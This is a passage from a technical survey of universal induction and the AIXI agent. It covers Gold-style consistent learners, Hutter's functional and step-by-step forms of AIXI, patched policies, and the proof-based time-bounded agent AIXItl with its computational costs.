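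At that step, the silent program has far more weight than all the programs that print a wrong symbol, since those need roughly 1,000 extra bits. Almost all the eliminated weight therefore counted in favour of the law. Some fairly short programs that remain will still break the law later, at a step that is easy to describe, so belief in the law falls.

With the normalised prior, there are no silent programs to eliminate. Among the programs that print a wrong symbol at step t, the split between those that support the law and those that contradict it stays within fixed limits, while the odds on the law among the remaining programs grow without bound. From some step on, every observation therefore raises belief in the law.

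Belief in the law tends to 1 with either prior, so M still learns the law despite the drops. The advantage of normalisation is also limited to computable sequences. Leike and Hutter construct an incomputable sequence on which belief in a true law drops infinitely often even under the normalised prior. Their method does not settle the question for random data.

They argue that Nicod's criterion is wrong anyway, and use an example by the statistician I. J. Good. One world contains 100 black ravens and a million other birds. Another contains 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. If a randomly chosen bird is a black raven, this favours the second world, where the law is false, by about ten to one. The example shows convincingly that a black raven can be evidence against the law, but it doesn't explain the endless drops under M, which come from counting a program that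 has run out of predictions as support for the law.

### Learners that name one program at a time

M keeps the weight of a program that has not produced the next symbol until that symbol arrives, so it never has to determine whether the program will produce one. A computable learner that commits to one program does have to determine this. E. Mark Gold studied such learners in 1967. The learner is an algorithm that receives the values f(0), f(1), f(2), … of an unknown function f and outputs a program after receiving each value. It succeeds if it eventually settles on one program that computes f, even if it never detects that it has done so.

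Gold's method, identification by enumeration, goes through a fixed list of programs and names the first one that agrees with all the values so far. This works if every program on the list always produces a value. The learner may have to discard every earlier program before reaching the nth. *Learning Recursive Functions* (Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes a faster method by Jānis Bārzdiņš and Rūsiņš Freivalds for predicting functions whose values are 0 or 1. It follows the majority of the surviving programs in successively larger blocks of the list, and makes on the order of log n errors. Each error eliminates at least half of the surviving programs in the current block, much as each error halves the surviving weight in the proof for M.

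Gold's method fails on a list of all programs. Suppose the learner has named program 17, which agrees with the first ten values, and the eleventh value arrives. The learner runs program 17 on the new input and gets no output. If it keeps waiting, it may wait forever. If it moves on, it may abandon the right program just before that program produces its output, and a learner that does this repeatedly may never settle. A list of programs that always produce an output avoids the problem, but any such list that an algorithm can generate leaves out some computable functions.

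Some classes of functions are learnable only by learners that sometimes name programs inconsistent with the data they have seen. A program is inconsistent if it gives a wrong value, or no value at all, for any of that data. Requiring learners to name only consistent programs seems reasonable, but it makes these classes unlearnable. Wiehagen and Zeugmann, in *Ignoring Data May be the Only Way to Learn Efficiently*, credit Bārzdiņš in 1974 and Lenore and Manuel Blum in 1975 with discovering this independently.

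One such class consists of sequences that contain a description of themselves. If all programs are numbered, a sequence belongs to the class when its last value greater than 1 is the number of a program that prints the whole sequence. A simple learner names the program whose number is the most recent value greater than 1. If the sequence begins 5, 0, 1, 9, 0, 1, it names program 5 at first and switches to program 9 at the fourth value. If no later value is greater than 1, program 9 is correct. The learner never checks a program's output against the values it has seen, and program 5 may print nothing or something different.

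No learner that always names consistent programs can learn this class. Wiehagen and Zeugmann give a proof that runs as follows:

1. Any finite sequence is the beginning of some sequence in the class, because one can write a program that prints the given beginning, then its own number and then zeros. A consistent learner must therefore name a program that reproduces the data, whatever finite sequence it receives.
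2. Let s be any beginning. If a 0 comes next, the learner must name a program that prints a 0 in that position, and if a 1 comes next, it must name one that prints a 1. These are different programs, so at least one of them differs from the program that the learner named after s.
3. Now write a program that first prints its own number. At each later step it simulates the learner on both possible continuations and prints a bit that makes the learner change its hypothesis.
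4. The resulting sequence belongs to the class, since it consists of the number of its own program followed by bits. But the learner changes its hypothesis at every step and never settles.

Wiehagen and Zeugmann say the difficulty arises because no algorithm can decide in general whether a program is consistent with the data. A consistent learner can learn a class if and only if some list of programs covers the class and an algorithm can decide whether a given program on the list agrees with data from the class.

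This is sometimes possible even when no algorithm can decide which programs are silent. One example is hypotheses of the form "the value at x is the number of steps that program i needs on input x". To check whether the value is 500, we run program i on x for 500 steps and see whether it stops at exactly that point, so we don't need to know whether it would ever stop.

Zeugmann and Zilles report results for a weaker requirement, under which a learner must be consistent only with data that are at least a fixed number of steps old. Each additional step of delay makes more classes learnable, but no fixed delay makes every class learnable that an unrestricted learner can learn.

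Rolf Wiehagen also studied learners that may name a program that gives no output on known data, but never one that gives a wrong value there. These learners can learn more than fully consistent ones, but they still cannot learn the self-describing class. If such a learner names the same program after s, after s followed by 0 and after s followed by 1, that program must give no output at the new position, since it cannot output both bits. The program is therefore wrong whichever bit comes next. A sequence built as in step 3 thus forces the learner either to change its hypothesis infinitely often or to name wrong programs infinitely often. To learn some classes, a computable learner must therefore be free to name programs that the data have already refuted.

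A limit on running time makes consistency decidable, and computable versions of AIXI rely on such limits, but checking can still take too long. Wiehagen and Zeugmann show this with patterns such as a x₁ x₂ b, where each variable stands for any non-empty string of letters. This pattern produces aabbb but not aabba. The learner has to find an unknown pattern from strings labelled as fitting or not fitting it. A consistent learner can go through all patterns in order and name the first that agrees with the labels. But if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no consistent learner can do the task in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the length of the data).

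An earlier method by Steffen Lange and Wiehagen computes each hypothesis in polynomial time by using only the shortest strings that fit. Its hypotheses disagree with the data most of the time, but it eventually settles on the right pattern. If the strings arrive in lexicographic order, a learner can be both fast and consistent, so the computation needed for consistency here depends partly on the order of the data.

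## 2000: AIXI keeps only environments and policies that fit the history

An agent must choose actions as well as explain its data, so AIXI, as Hutter defined it in 2000, searches through both environment programs and policies. It uses only those that fit the history. Removing the environment programs that don't fit changes what AIXI expects to happen, but removing policies never changes which action it takes, provided that it scores every policy from the actual history onward.

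### Policies in a known environment

Suppose first that the agent knows its environment program q and q is deterministic. Let R(p, q) be the total reward from the current step t to the last step m that the agent counts, when policy p and environment q run together from the first step. At the first step, the best policy is the one with the highest R(p, q).

Consider an environment that lasts two steps and offers the actions L and R:

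| Actions | Reward at step 1 | Reward at step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, L | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| L, R | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| R, L | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R, R | 0 | 5 | 5 |

"Always L" is the best policy overall, but at step 2 it earns only 1, while "always R" earns 5. This contradicts an inequality in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which states that the best policy overall also earns at least as much as every other policy from any later step on. In 2003, Hutter added the missing condition, which limits the comparison to policies that share the best policy's history. The inequality then holds because a policy with the same history has earned the same amount before step t, so if it earned more from step t on, it would have a higher total than the best policy, which is impossible.

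An agent that has pressed L can no longer get the 5. If it pressed R at step 2 because "always R" scores 5 there, it would earn 0 instead of 1.

### The functional form

AIXI does not know its environment. At step t it has taken the actions a_1 … a_(t−1), or a_<t for short, and received the percepts e_<t. Together these make up the history h. The set of consistent environments contains every environment program that prints the actual percepts when it reads the actual actions:

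Q(h) = { q : q(a_<t) = e_<t }.

The set of consistent policies contains every policy that outputs the actual actions when it reads the actual percepts, and then adds some next action a_t:

P(h) = { p : p(e_<t) = a_<t a_t for some a_t }.

A policy in this notation takes only percepts as input and outputs the list of all its actions, from the first step to the current one.

If any p from P(h) and any q from Q(h) are run together from the beginning, they repeat the actual history up to step t−1, because both are consistent with it. From step t on, the run shows what q predicts would happen if the agent followed p.

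The value of a consistent policy is the average of these predicted rewards, weighted by the environment programs' prior weights:

V(p | h) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q) R(p, q) / Σ 2^−ℓ(q), with both sums over the q in Q(h).

Hutter first writes this formula for any probabilities over environment programs. They may describe real chance in the world or the agent's ignorance of which program is the true one, and the calculation is the same. Setting the probabilities to 2^−ℓ(q) turns the agent into AIXI. The denominator is the same for all policies, so AIXI can ignore it when comparing them. This gives AIXI's action in what Hutter calls the functional form:

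a_t = arg max over a_t of [ max over p with p(e_<t) = a_<t a_t of [ Σ over q with q(a_<t) = e_<t of 2^−ℓ(q) R(p, q) ] ].

"Arg max" means the action for which the expression in brackets is largest. The innermost part adds up the weighted rewards of one policy over all consistent environments. The middle part finds the best consistent policy that takes a_t next. AIXI takes the action whose best policy scores highest and discards the rest of that policy. Once the next percept arrives, it searches again with the longer history.

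This formula sums over environment programs, giving each a weight that depends on its length. It gives policies no weights and uses only the best one, however long it is.

### The step-by-step form

Hutter's other formula for AIXI doesn't mention policies:

a_t = arg max_(a_t) Σ_(e_t) max_(a_(t+1)) Σ_(e_(t+1)) … max_(a_m) Σ_(e_m) (r_t + … + r_m) × ξ(e_1 … e_m ‖ a_1 … a_m).

Here r_i is the reward in percept e_i, and ξ is the universal mixture. The actions and percepts before step t are the actual history. Those from step t on are possible futures, which form a tree that branches alternately by action and by percept. The agent picks the best action at each action branch and averages over percepts, because it does not control them.

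Hutter states that the two forms always choose the same action. The 2000 paper proves this for an agent at step 2 that counts rewards up to step 3, and the general proof works the same way:

1. The history is a_1 e_1. What matters about a consistent policy is its second action, a_2, and a rule f that gives its third action for each possible percept e_2.
2. Group the consistent environment programs by the percepts e_2 and e_3 that they print in response to this policy. All programs in a group give the same reward, r_2 + r_3, and their total weight is ξ(e_1 e_2 e_3 ‖ a_1 a_2 f(e_2)).
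3. The policy's score is therefore the sum of (r_2 + r_3) × ξ(e_1 e_2 e_3 ‖ a_1 a_2 f(e_2)) over all e_2 and e_3. AIXI looks for the a_2 and f that make this sum largest.
4. The action that f gives for one percept has no effect on the terms for the other percepts. Finding the best f is therefore the same as finding the best third action separately for each e_2, so the maximum can move inside the sum over e_2. This gives the step-by-step form.

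The last step is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that e_2 is either red or green, and that the table gives the weighted reward for each rule:

| Rule for the third action | Part from red | Part from green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always L | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Always R | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| L after red, R after green | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| R after red, L after green | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The best of the four rules scores 5. Choosing separately for red and green also gives 5, with 3 from red and 2 from green. An agent that had to fix its third action before seeing e_2 would get only 3, so the maxima and sums must stay in chronological order.

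The proof assumes that all environment programs keep printing percepts up to step m. If some stop printing earlier, one must also decide what reward to assign to the missing percepts.

Hutter uses the functional form for theory and the step-by-step form for explicit calculations. With two actions, two possible percepts and ten steps, a policy must specify an action for each of 1,023 possible percept sequences, so there are 2^1023 policies. The tree in the step-by-step form has only 4^10 complete futures, or about a million.

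### Where the policies went

The step-by-step form maximizes only over actions from step t onwards. Past actions appear only as fixed inputs to ξ. The tree has a branch for every possible way of continuing from the actual history, so no policy could offer a further option. The calculation doesn't use what a policy would have done in the past.

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) describes a computable agent based on AIXI. It calls the search through the tree "planning" and the mixture over programs "learning". In these terms, consistency with the past matters for learning but not for planning.

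Environment programs remain in the formula because ξ includes the past percepts, and only programs consistent with those percepts contribute to it. Percepts that the agent only imagines also eliminate programs. Suppose that two programs each have weight 1/2, and that one places a prize worth 1 behind the left door while the other places it behind the right door. The agent has two steps and may open only one door, but it can first look through a window that shows where the prize is. If it opens a door at once, its expected reward is 1/2. If it looks first, the tree has one branch for each possible observation. In the branch where it sees the prize on the left, only the left-door program still has weight, and opening the left door adds 1/2 to the score. The other branch also adds 1/2, so looking first scores 1. AIXI therefore looks first, without any extra reward for gathering information.

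Past percepts matter to AIXI even when the past has no direct effect on the future. Hutter shows that when an agent plays a series of separate chess games against an opponent whose behaviour it knows exactly, its best move depends only on the current game, because the probabilities of the earlier games drop out of the calculation. AIXI starts without knowing the rules, so it needs the earlier games to find out which programs describe chess.

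### The patched twin

To show that ignoring inconsistent policies costs nothing, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* gives every policy p a partner, written p̃. If p is consistent with the history, p̃ is p itself. If p is inconsistent, p̃ is a patched twin, which copies the agent's actual actions up to step t−1 and then does whatever p does. In symbols, where p outputs

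p(e_<t) = b_1 … b_(t−1) a_t,

the twin outputs

p̃(e_<t) = a_1 … a_(t−1) a_t.

The twin replaces only the past actions b_1 … b_(t−1). It takes the same action as p at step t, and from then on it responds to percepts just as p does. The twin is always consistent, so Hutter can use it to extend the definition of value to all policies:

V(p | h) = (1/N) Σ over q in Q(h) of 2^−ℓ(q) R(p̃, q),

where N is the total weight of the consistent environments. With this definition, Hutter notes, the maximum in the functional form can run over all policies. The reason takes two steps. Adding the inconsistent policies cannot lower the maximum, since the consistent ones keep their old values. It can't raise the maximum either, because each inconsistent policy has the value of its twin, which was already among the candidates. A policy and its twin also agree on the action at step t, so AIXI's choice stays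 the same.

The twin must contain the past actions, or at least the corrections, so it is usually a longer program than p. This makes no difference to AIXI, which has no preference for short policies. It can matter for an agent that limits the length or running time of its policies, as Hutter's time-bounded AIXItl does.

One can also patch an environment program q that has printed a wrong percept. The patched version prints the actual percepts up to step t−1 and then continues as q would. It fits the history and is already part of AIXI's sum, but its extra length lowers its weight. Suppose q made a single error in its first million percepts. The patch must specify when the error occurred, which typically takes about 20 bits, and what the right percept was, so the patched program has less than about a millionth of q's original weight. A refuted environment program therefore still contributes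 its predictions through patched versions, but with much less influence.

### An imagined past

Without the patch, an agent can choose the wrong action. Suppose the actions are again L and R, each percept is just a reward of 0 or 1, and only two environment programs matter. Both give a reward of 0 at step 1, whatever the agent does.

- Environment A has weight 1/2. It pays 1 at step 2 only if the agent has taken R both times.
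- Environment B has weight 1/4. It pays 1 at step 2 only if the second action is L.

At step 1 the agent looks only one step ahead. It expects a reward of 0 from either action and breaks the tie by taking L. A one-step horizon is a poor choice in general. Hutter points out that an agent with such a horizon would play chess very badly, because the reward comes only at the end of a game.

The reward is 0, as both programs predicted, so both are still consistent at step 2. The agent now scores all four possible policies. One method runs each policy with the surviving environments from the beginning, including the first action that policy would have taken. Hutter's method uses the patched twins. The table omits the common factor 1/N.

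| Policy | Score on its own past | Score from the actual history |
|---|---|---|
| L, then L | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| L, then R | 0 | 0 |
| R, then L | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| R, then R | 1/2 | 0 |

If each policy is scored on the past it would have produced, "always R" scores 1/2, because environment A rewards the sequence R, R. "Always L" scores 1/4, so the agent takes R. But its first action was L, so the actual sequence is L, R, which neither environment rewards. From the actual history, L scores 1/4 and R scores 0. Since N is 3/4, the agent would have given up a one-in-three chance of a reward by taking R.

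The agent can avoid the error and take L by either ignoring or patching the two policies that start with R. If it instead ignores environment B, it loses its only reason to prefer L. Ignoring B would have been right if B had predicted a reward of 1 at step 1, because the actual reward of 0 would have refuted it.

With longer histories, running a policy from the start can also give it percepts that the agent never received. Suppose the agent first took L and saw a green light, but environment A would have responded to R with a red one. If we run "always R" or any other R-first policy with A from the start, the policy gets a red light before its second action. The condition p(e_<t) = a_<t a_t in the functional form prevents this by giving every policy as input the percepts that the agent actually received.

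### Policies that read the whole history

In later papers, a policy usually takes past actions as well as percepts as input. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define the value of a policy at a history as the expected reward if the policy chooses every action from that history on. This definition includes the patch, because the value doesn't depend on what the policy would have done earlier. They call a policy optimal in an environment if it has the highest possible value at every history, including histories the policy would never produce. They define AIXI as a policy that is optimal in the mixture ξ, as do Kim and Lee.

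The older and newer definitions can give the same rule different values. One example is the rule "start with R, then keep repeating your last action", applied after L and a reward of 0. A policy that reads only percepts computes its last action as R, so the version patched to fit the history takes R next and scores 0. A policy that reads the actual history repeats L and scores 1/4. The maximum value is the same under both definitions because both include every possible continuation.

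### What the history tests

AIXI tests an environment program only on the actions it has taken. With two actions available at each step, ten steps test the program on just one of 1,024 possible action sequences.

In the L and R example, environment A fit the history because it predicted a reward of 0 after L. The history contains no evidence about what follows R, R, so the score of 1/2 for "always R" came from a prediction that the agent had never tested and, at step 2, could no longer test. Patching removes such predictions from the comparison. AIXI still relies on untested predictions about what each action would do next, as any agent must if it considers something new.

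Solomonoff's 1978 bound carries over to agents in a form that reflects this limitation. Veness and colleagues give a proof for any fixed sequence of actions. If μ is the true environment and is computable, then

Σ_t E[ Σ_(e_t) (μ(e_t | h, a_t) − ξ(e_t | h, a_t))² ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2,

where h is the history before step t. Hutter calls the actions "pure spectators" in this proof. Both μ and ξ take them as given, so the argument for passive prediction goes through almost unchanged. But the bound covers only predictions about the actions in the sequence. An agent that only ever presses the left button may stay wrong about the right one.

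To choose well, an agent needs accurate predictions for the actions it rejects as well as the one it takes. Hutter recognised in 2000 that the convergence of ξ to μ does not guarantee this.

### Hutter's intelligence order

The extended value also lets Hutter compare any two policies. He calls p at least as intelligent as p′, written p ⪰ p′, if

V(p | h) ≥ V(p′ | h) for every history h.

This definition needs the patch, since most histories contain actions that p or p′ would not have taken.

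Many pairs of policies have no ranking under this order. The example gives these scores at step 2, again without the factor 1/N:

| History | Always L | Always R |
|---|---|---|
| L, then reward 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| R, then reward 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

"Always L" does better after L and "always R" does better after R, so neither is at least as intelligent as the other. Hutter asked how useful the order would be for comparing policies of intermediate intelligence. The later Legg–Hutter intelligence measure avoids the problem by using only the value before any history. It gives each policy a single number, here 1/2 for "always R" and 1/4 for "always L". But what a policy would do after a history it could never produce itself doesn't affect that number.

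According to Hutter, AIXI is at least as intelligent as every other policy. This follows from AIXI's definition if we treat AIXI as a rule that makes a new choice from the actual history at each step, but not if we treat it as a program that reads only percepts. Suppose AIXI counts both steps of the example from the start. It takes R first, and after a reward of 0 it takes R again. A percept-only version of this policy also takes R after the history "L, then reward 0", where it scores 0 and "always L" scores 1/4. The step-by-step version chooses L there. The last step the agent counts must also stay fixed, because an agent whose horizon moves may later abandon the plan its earlier choices depended on.

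AIXI ranks first in the order, which means that no policy has a higher expected reward from any history, averaged over all consistent environments with weights 2^−ℓ(q). A policy can still do better than AIXI in the true environment. In the example, AIXI with a two-step horizon takes R twice and has an expected reward of 1/2. If environment B is true, AIXI earns nothing, while "always L" earns 1.

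The order also uses the same weights that AIXI uses to choose its actions, so AIXI would come first whatever the weights were. A different universal machine gives different weights and a different order, and Leike and Hutter found that an AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum on another machine's intelligence measure. AIXI's first place therefore means little unless the weights are reasonable.

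Hutter wanted a stronger result, which he called universal optimality. An agent is universally optimal if it can learn any learnable task and no other program could learn significantly faster. He argued that proving his order reliably measures intelligence would also prove that AIXI is universally optimal. He believed the order is reliable but did not prove it, and the 2003 paper says only that "we expect AIXI to be universally optimal".

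## 2000 to 2007: why the time-bounded agent AIXItl keeps inconsistent policies

No computer can run AIXI, so Hutter designed a computable agent, AIXItl. He introduced it in 2000 and described it more fully in his 2003 paper, published in 2007. AIXItl chooses among ready-made policy programs. It should do at least as well as any policy program that is at most l bits long, needs at most T units of computing time per step and can justify its choices. We write the time limit as T instead of t because t already stands for the current step.

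AIXI loses nothing by ignoring policies that would have acted differently in the past. AIXItl has to keep them.

### From short environments to short policies

Ideally, AIXItl would itself need only time T per step, but Hutter doubted that such an agent exists. He settled for about 2^l × T, which is enough time to run every program of l bits and follow the best one. Running all short programs was already a familiar idea, and Hutter contributed a way to pick the best of them.

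He first considered a simpler approach, which keeps AIXI's formula but averages only over environment programs that are at most l bits long and respond within time T. The agent still searches the tree of future actions and percepts, which takes about 2^l times as long as the same search in a known environment. That search is very slow even in a known environment. In chess, the agent would be sure to match only opponents that choose their moves by brute-force search within time T, and such opponents play very badly.

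AIXItl therefore limits the policies instead. A policy can be any program within those limits, including one that uses shortcuts, and it can store information on its work tape between steps. AIXItl does not limit the environment programs, and a policy's value still depends on all the environments that fit the history.

### Why the patch no longer works

AIXI can replace an inconsistent policy with its patched twin, but the twin must store or compute the corrections to the past actions. Suppose l is 20 and a 20-bit program disagreed with the agent at 30 steps, in no regular pattern. Its twin is well over 20 bits long, so AIXItl does not consider it. If the pattern is regular, the twin may be short enough but too slow.

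The consistent programs could even run out. There are about two million programs of at most 20 bits, and each produces one sequence of actions for given percepts. With two actions to choose from, 30 steps allow about a billion sequences, so at least 511 out of every 512 sequences match none of these programs. AIXItl's actions come from switching between programs, a process that takes far longer than T per step, so we have no reason to expect that any program within the limits would have produced the same actions.

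Even if some consistent programs remain, the best program may be an inconsistent one. Suppose that only two programs are available, and that we have a reliable estimate of what each would earn from the current step on:

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | takes L, estimate 6 | takes R, estimate 5 |
| Step 2, after the agent took L | takes L, estimate 1 | takes R, estimate 4 |

At step 1 the agent follows A. The next percept lowers A's estimated value, and B's estimate is now higher. If the agent had discarded B for choosing a different action at step 1, it would have only A, with an estimate of 1. Hutter gives the same reason for comparing all the programs at every step.

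B can only be useful at step 2 if it has the right history. If it read only percepts, it would proceed as if the agent had taken R. AIXItl therefore gives every program both the percepts and the actions actually taken. This has the same effect as the patch without making the program longer, because the past actions arrive as input. A program may still ignore this input, but its next action then depends on a past that never happened, and it will probably earn less reward.

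### Claims that are never too high

AIXItl should follow the program with the highest value, where the value of p is

V(p | h) = Σ over q in Q(h) of 2^−ℓ(q) R(p, q).

Q(h) is again the set of environment programs consistent with the history h. R(p, q) is the reward that p would collect in q if it took over now, after the actions and percepts in h. No program can compute this value exactly, so Hutter has each policy program supply its own estimate. At each step the program outputs a number w_t, its claimed value, followed by an action b_t:

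p(a_1 e_1 … a_(t−1) e_(t−1)) = w_1 b_1 … w_t b_t.

Hutter calls such programs extended chronological programs. The actions b_1 … b_(t−1) may differ from the actions a_1 … a_(t−1) that the agent took.

If any claim were allowed, a useless program that always output a claim of one million would win every comparison. Hutter therefore requires each program to be a valid approximation, written VA(p), which means that

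w_t ≤ V(p | h) for every step t and every history h.

The value that a policy p reports may be too low but never too high. This condition also applies to histories that p would never have produced, because AIXItl may run p after any history.

A program can find safe claims by running environment programs. Suppose it has found two that reproduce the history, a 3-bit one that would give it a future reward of 4 and a 5-bit one that would give it 8. These contribute 4/8 + 8/32 = 0.75 to V, so any claim up to 0.75 is safe. Any environment programs still running can only add to the sum, as long as no reward is negative. Hutter needs this assumption only for AIXItl.

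The formula leaves out the division by N, the total weight of the consistent environments. Dividing by N would make claims unsafe, because each newly discovered consistent environment raises N and could lower the quotient below an earlier claim.

A policy program can also justify a claim by reasoning about environment programs without running them. For example, a short, slow program and a long, fast one may both compute the digits of π. The short one has far more weight in V. If a policy program contains a proof that the two are equivalent, it can run the fast one and count the weight of the slow one.

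AIXItl requires a mathematical proof that a program is a valid approximation, because the condition covers too many possible histories to establish by testing. The proof is easy for some programs, such as one that always outputs a claim of 0, or one that verifies each claim before outputting it and otherwise outputs 0.

### The algorithm

Hutter's algorithm has a preparation phase, steps 1 to 3, and a cycle that it repeats for as long as the agent acts:

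1. Write down every string of l_P bits, where l_P is a limit on the length of proofs. Check which strings are proofs of VA(p) for some program p, and keep those programs.
2. Remove the programs longer than l bits.
3. Put a timer on each remaining program. If it has not produced its claim and action within time T, stop it, set its claim to 0 and fill in an arbitrary action.
4. Run all these programs on the actual history.
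5. Take the action of the program with the highest claim.
6. Receive the next percept, add the action and the percept to every program's input, and return to step 4.

Because of the timer, AIXItl never has to determine whether a program that has produced no output would eventually produce some, which no algorithm can do in general. The cycle never removes a program. No matter how often a program has proposed actions different from those the agent took, it still runs at the next step, and the agent follows it if its claimed value is the highest.

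Hutter sees a resemblance between AIXItl and human thinking. People consider several possible reactions, estimate the consequences of each as well as they can in the time available, and choose the best. Unlike people, AIXItl needs rigorous proofs and finds them by blind search.

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* uses a similar search to speed up a given program. The search looks for proofs that some other program computes the same results within a stated time, and the algorithm runs the program with the lowest time bound found so far. AIXItl has no given program whose results it could reproduce, so its proofs are about value.

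### The optimality theorem and its price

Hutter calls a program p effectively at least as intelligent as a program p′ if p's claimed value is at least as high as that of p′ after every history. This effective intelligence order replaces his earlier order for AIXI, which compared the values themselves.

The theorem states that AIXItl is effectively at least as intelligent as every program p that

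- is at most l bits long,
- needs at most time T per step, and
- has a proof of VA(p) that is at most l_P bits long.

The theorem follows directly because AIXItl's claim is the highest on its list, and p is on the list after every history. If AIXItl dropped p whenever p was inconsistent with the agent's actions, p's claim could be higher than all the remaining claims after some histories, and the theorem would fail.

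AIXItl's own program is short. Apart from a fixed set of instructions, it only has to contain the three limits, so its length grows like the logarithm of l × T × l_P. Its running time per step is proportional to 2^l × T. If T is one millisecond and we count 2^l programs, as Hutter does, a step takes this long:

| l | Programs | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 12 days |
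| 40 | about 1 trillion | 35 years |

A 20-bit program is shorter than three typed characters. The environment also has to pause while AIXItl computes. The theory allows this because it assumes the agent is outside its environment, which Wyeth and Hutter compare to a person playing a video game.

Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, points out that Levin search has the same factor of 2^l. Levin search is a general method for inversion problems, which involve finding an input that gives a known output. Since researchers had used Levin search successfully, he thought AIXItl might also work in toy environments.

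The search for proofs is a greater obstacle. It takes time proportional to l_P² × 2^l_P, because there are 2^l_P strings and checking each one takes about l_P² operations. (*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* had given the first factor as l_P.) With a limit of 100 bits, a computer that performs 10^18 operations per second would need about 400 million years. A useful limit would be much higher, since a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program. AIXItl performs this search only once, but Hutter expects it to take more computation than all later steps combined over any reasonable lifetime.

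### What the highest claim can miss

The theorem compares AIXItl only with programs that can justify their actions. A program might play excellent chess by a rule of thumb but always output a claim of 0, because it cannot prove anything about its future rewards. AIXItl would prefer a mediocre player with a justified claim of 0.001. Hutter doubts that, beyond a certain complexity, a program could find good actions without some kind of justification. But he concedes that this justification may not yield a reasonable estimate of V in reasonable time. There may also be efficient programs whose claims are never too high, but where no proof of this exists, or only one longer than l_P.

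A high claim also does not guarantee that AIXItl will earn that much, because AIXItl may switch programs partway through. Suppose program A has a two-step plan that would earn 10 at the second step, and its claim at step 1 is 10. AIXItl follows A. At step 2, A exceeds the time limit, so its claim becomes 0. Program B has a claim of 1, so AIXItl follows B and earns 1. Both claims were valid, since A would have earned 10 if it had been allowed to finish. The same can happen when A finishes in time but can no longer justify a high claim.

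Switching would be harmless if every claim were exact and the last step the agent counts stayed fixed, because AIXItl would then switch only to a program worth at least as much as the old one from that point on. AIXItl would earn at least its claim on average under a weaker condition, that each program's claim is no higher than the average of its next reward plus its next claim. The theorem requires neither condition, so its guarantee covers only the claims, and AIXItl may earn less than one of its candidates would have earned alone.

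### Continuing another program's game

Keeping inconsistent programs helps only if they can act usefully in the situation that other programs have created. Hutter illustrates this with chess, where continuing another player's game is usually very hard.

Suppose A is an aggressive player and B is a better player overall. A has the higher claim at the first move, perhaps only because it was easier to prove, so AIXItl follows A. A then gives up a rook for an attack that B does not know how to continue. B's value in this position is low, even though B would have won from the start. AIXItl may therefore be right to stay with A for the rest of the game, although following A at the first move was a mistake. In Hutter's terms, A has steered the environment in a direction it is specialised for.

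Once the game is over, the pieces return to their starting positions and B can take over without a disadvantage. Hutter expects no problem of this kind when the environment consists of independent episodes. In mathematical terms, the probability of the percepts, given the actions, is then a product with one factor for each episode:

μ = μ_1 × μ_2 × μ_3 × …

Each factor depends only on the actions and percepts of its own episode. An agent that knows μ can therefore ignore past episodes when it chooses an action, and any horizon that reaches the end of the current episode gives the same choice. A program that would have acted differently in all the earlier episodes is thus at no disadvantage in the next one.

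Real series of games may be less independent than they look. For example, if the total number of moves is fixed, a quick win leaves moves for more games, so how one game is played affects the rewards still available. Hutter thought looser forms of separation between episodes might also be enough, but did not prove it. In an environment that never resets, a better program may never get a good opportunity to take over.

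### Raising the limits

Hutter expected AIXItl to behave more and more like AIXI, "in some sense", as l, T and l_P increase. His argument uses a series of simple programs that approximate the highest possible value from below, each running longer than the last. Each program outputs the best action it has found, with the corresponding lower bound as its claim. These claims are provably valid and get arbitrarily close to the highest possible value along the series. When the limits are high enough to admit one of these programs, AIXItl's highest claim is at least as close to that value as the program's claim.

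As the limits rise, AIXItl will therefore eventually take only actions that AIXI would rate as best after any given history, though nobody can tell when the limits are high enough. If two actions are equally good, AIXItl may keep alternating between them as the limits rise, without losing reward. *On the Computability of AIXI* finds that such ties are a general difficulty, because it is hard to determine whether two values are exactly equal. The paper avoids this by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best.

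*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2018) proposes a different computable agent, UCAI. It allows environment programs of any length, but they must be written in a language in which every program finishes, so the agent can calculate the value of each action to any desired precision. Katayama adds random digits to the prior weights to make exact ties between values almost impossible.

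Katayama describes AIXItl as limiting the length of environment programs, which is true of the approach Hutter rejected but not of AIXItl. The comparison in the title of Katayama's paper therefore does not cover AIXItl's guarantee about policies. UCAI searches the tree of actions and percepts from the actual history, as AIXI does, so it has no list of policies and no inconsistent ones to discard. But it has to search the whole tree, and Hutter turned to ready-made policies to avoid that search.

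## 2002 to 2015: what AIXI is guaranteed to achieve, and where the guarantees fail

An agent with unlimited computing power would not need AIXItl's compromises, but it could still act badly because it may never test its predictions about the actions it rejects.

Most proofs about AIXI's performance use discounting instead of a fixed last step. A reward k steps ahead counts γ^k times as much as a reward now, where γ is below 1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the proofs rescale values to the same range, so a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1. With γ = 0.99, the agent looks roughly 100 steps ahead.

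### Accurate predictions about the agent's own policy

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that an agent learns the value of whatever policy it follows. Let V_ξ(p | h) be the value that the universal mixture ξ predicts for policy p after history h, and let V_μ(p | h) be p's value in the true environment μ. If the agent follows p in μ, and μ is one of the environments in the mixture, then

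V_ξ(p | h) − V_μ(p | h) → 0

with probability 1 as the history grows. Hutter had earlier proved a weaker version, in which the difference tends to zero on average.

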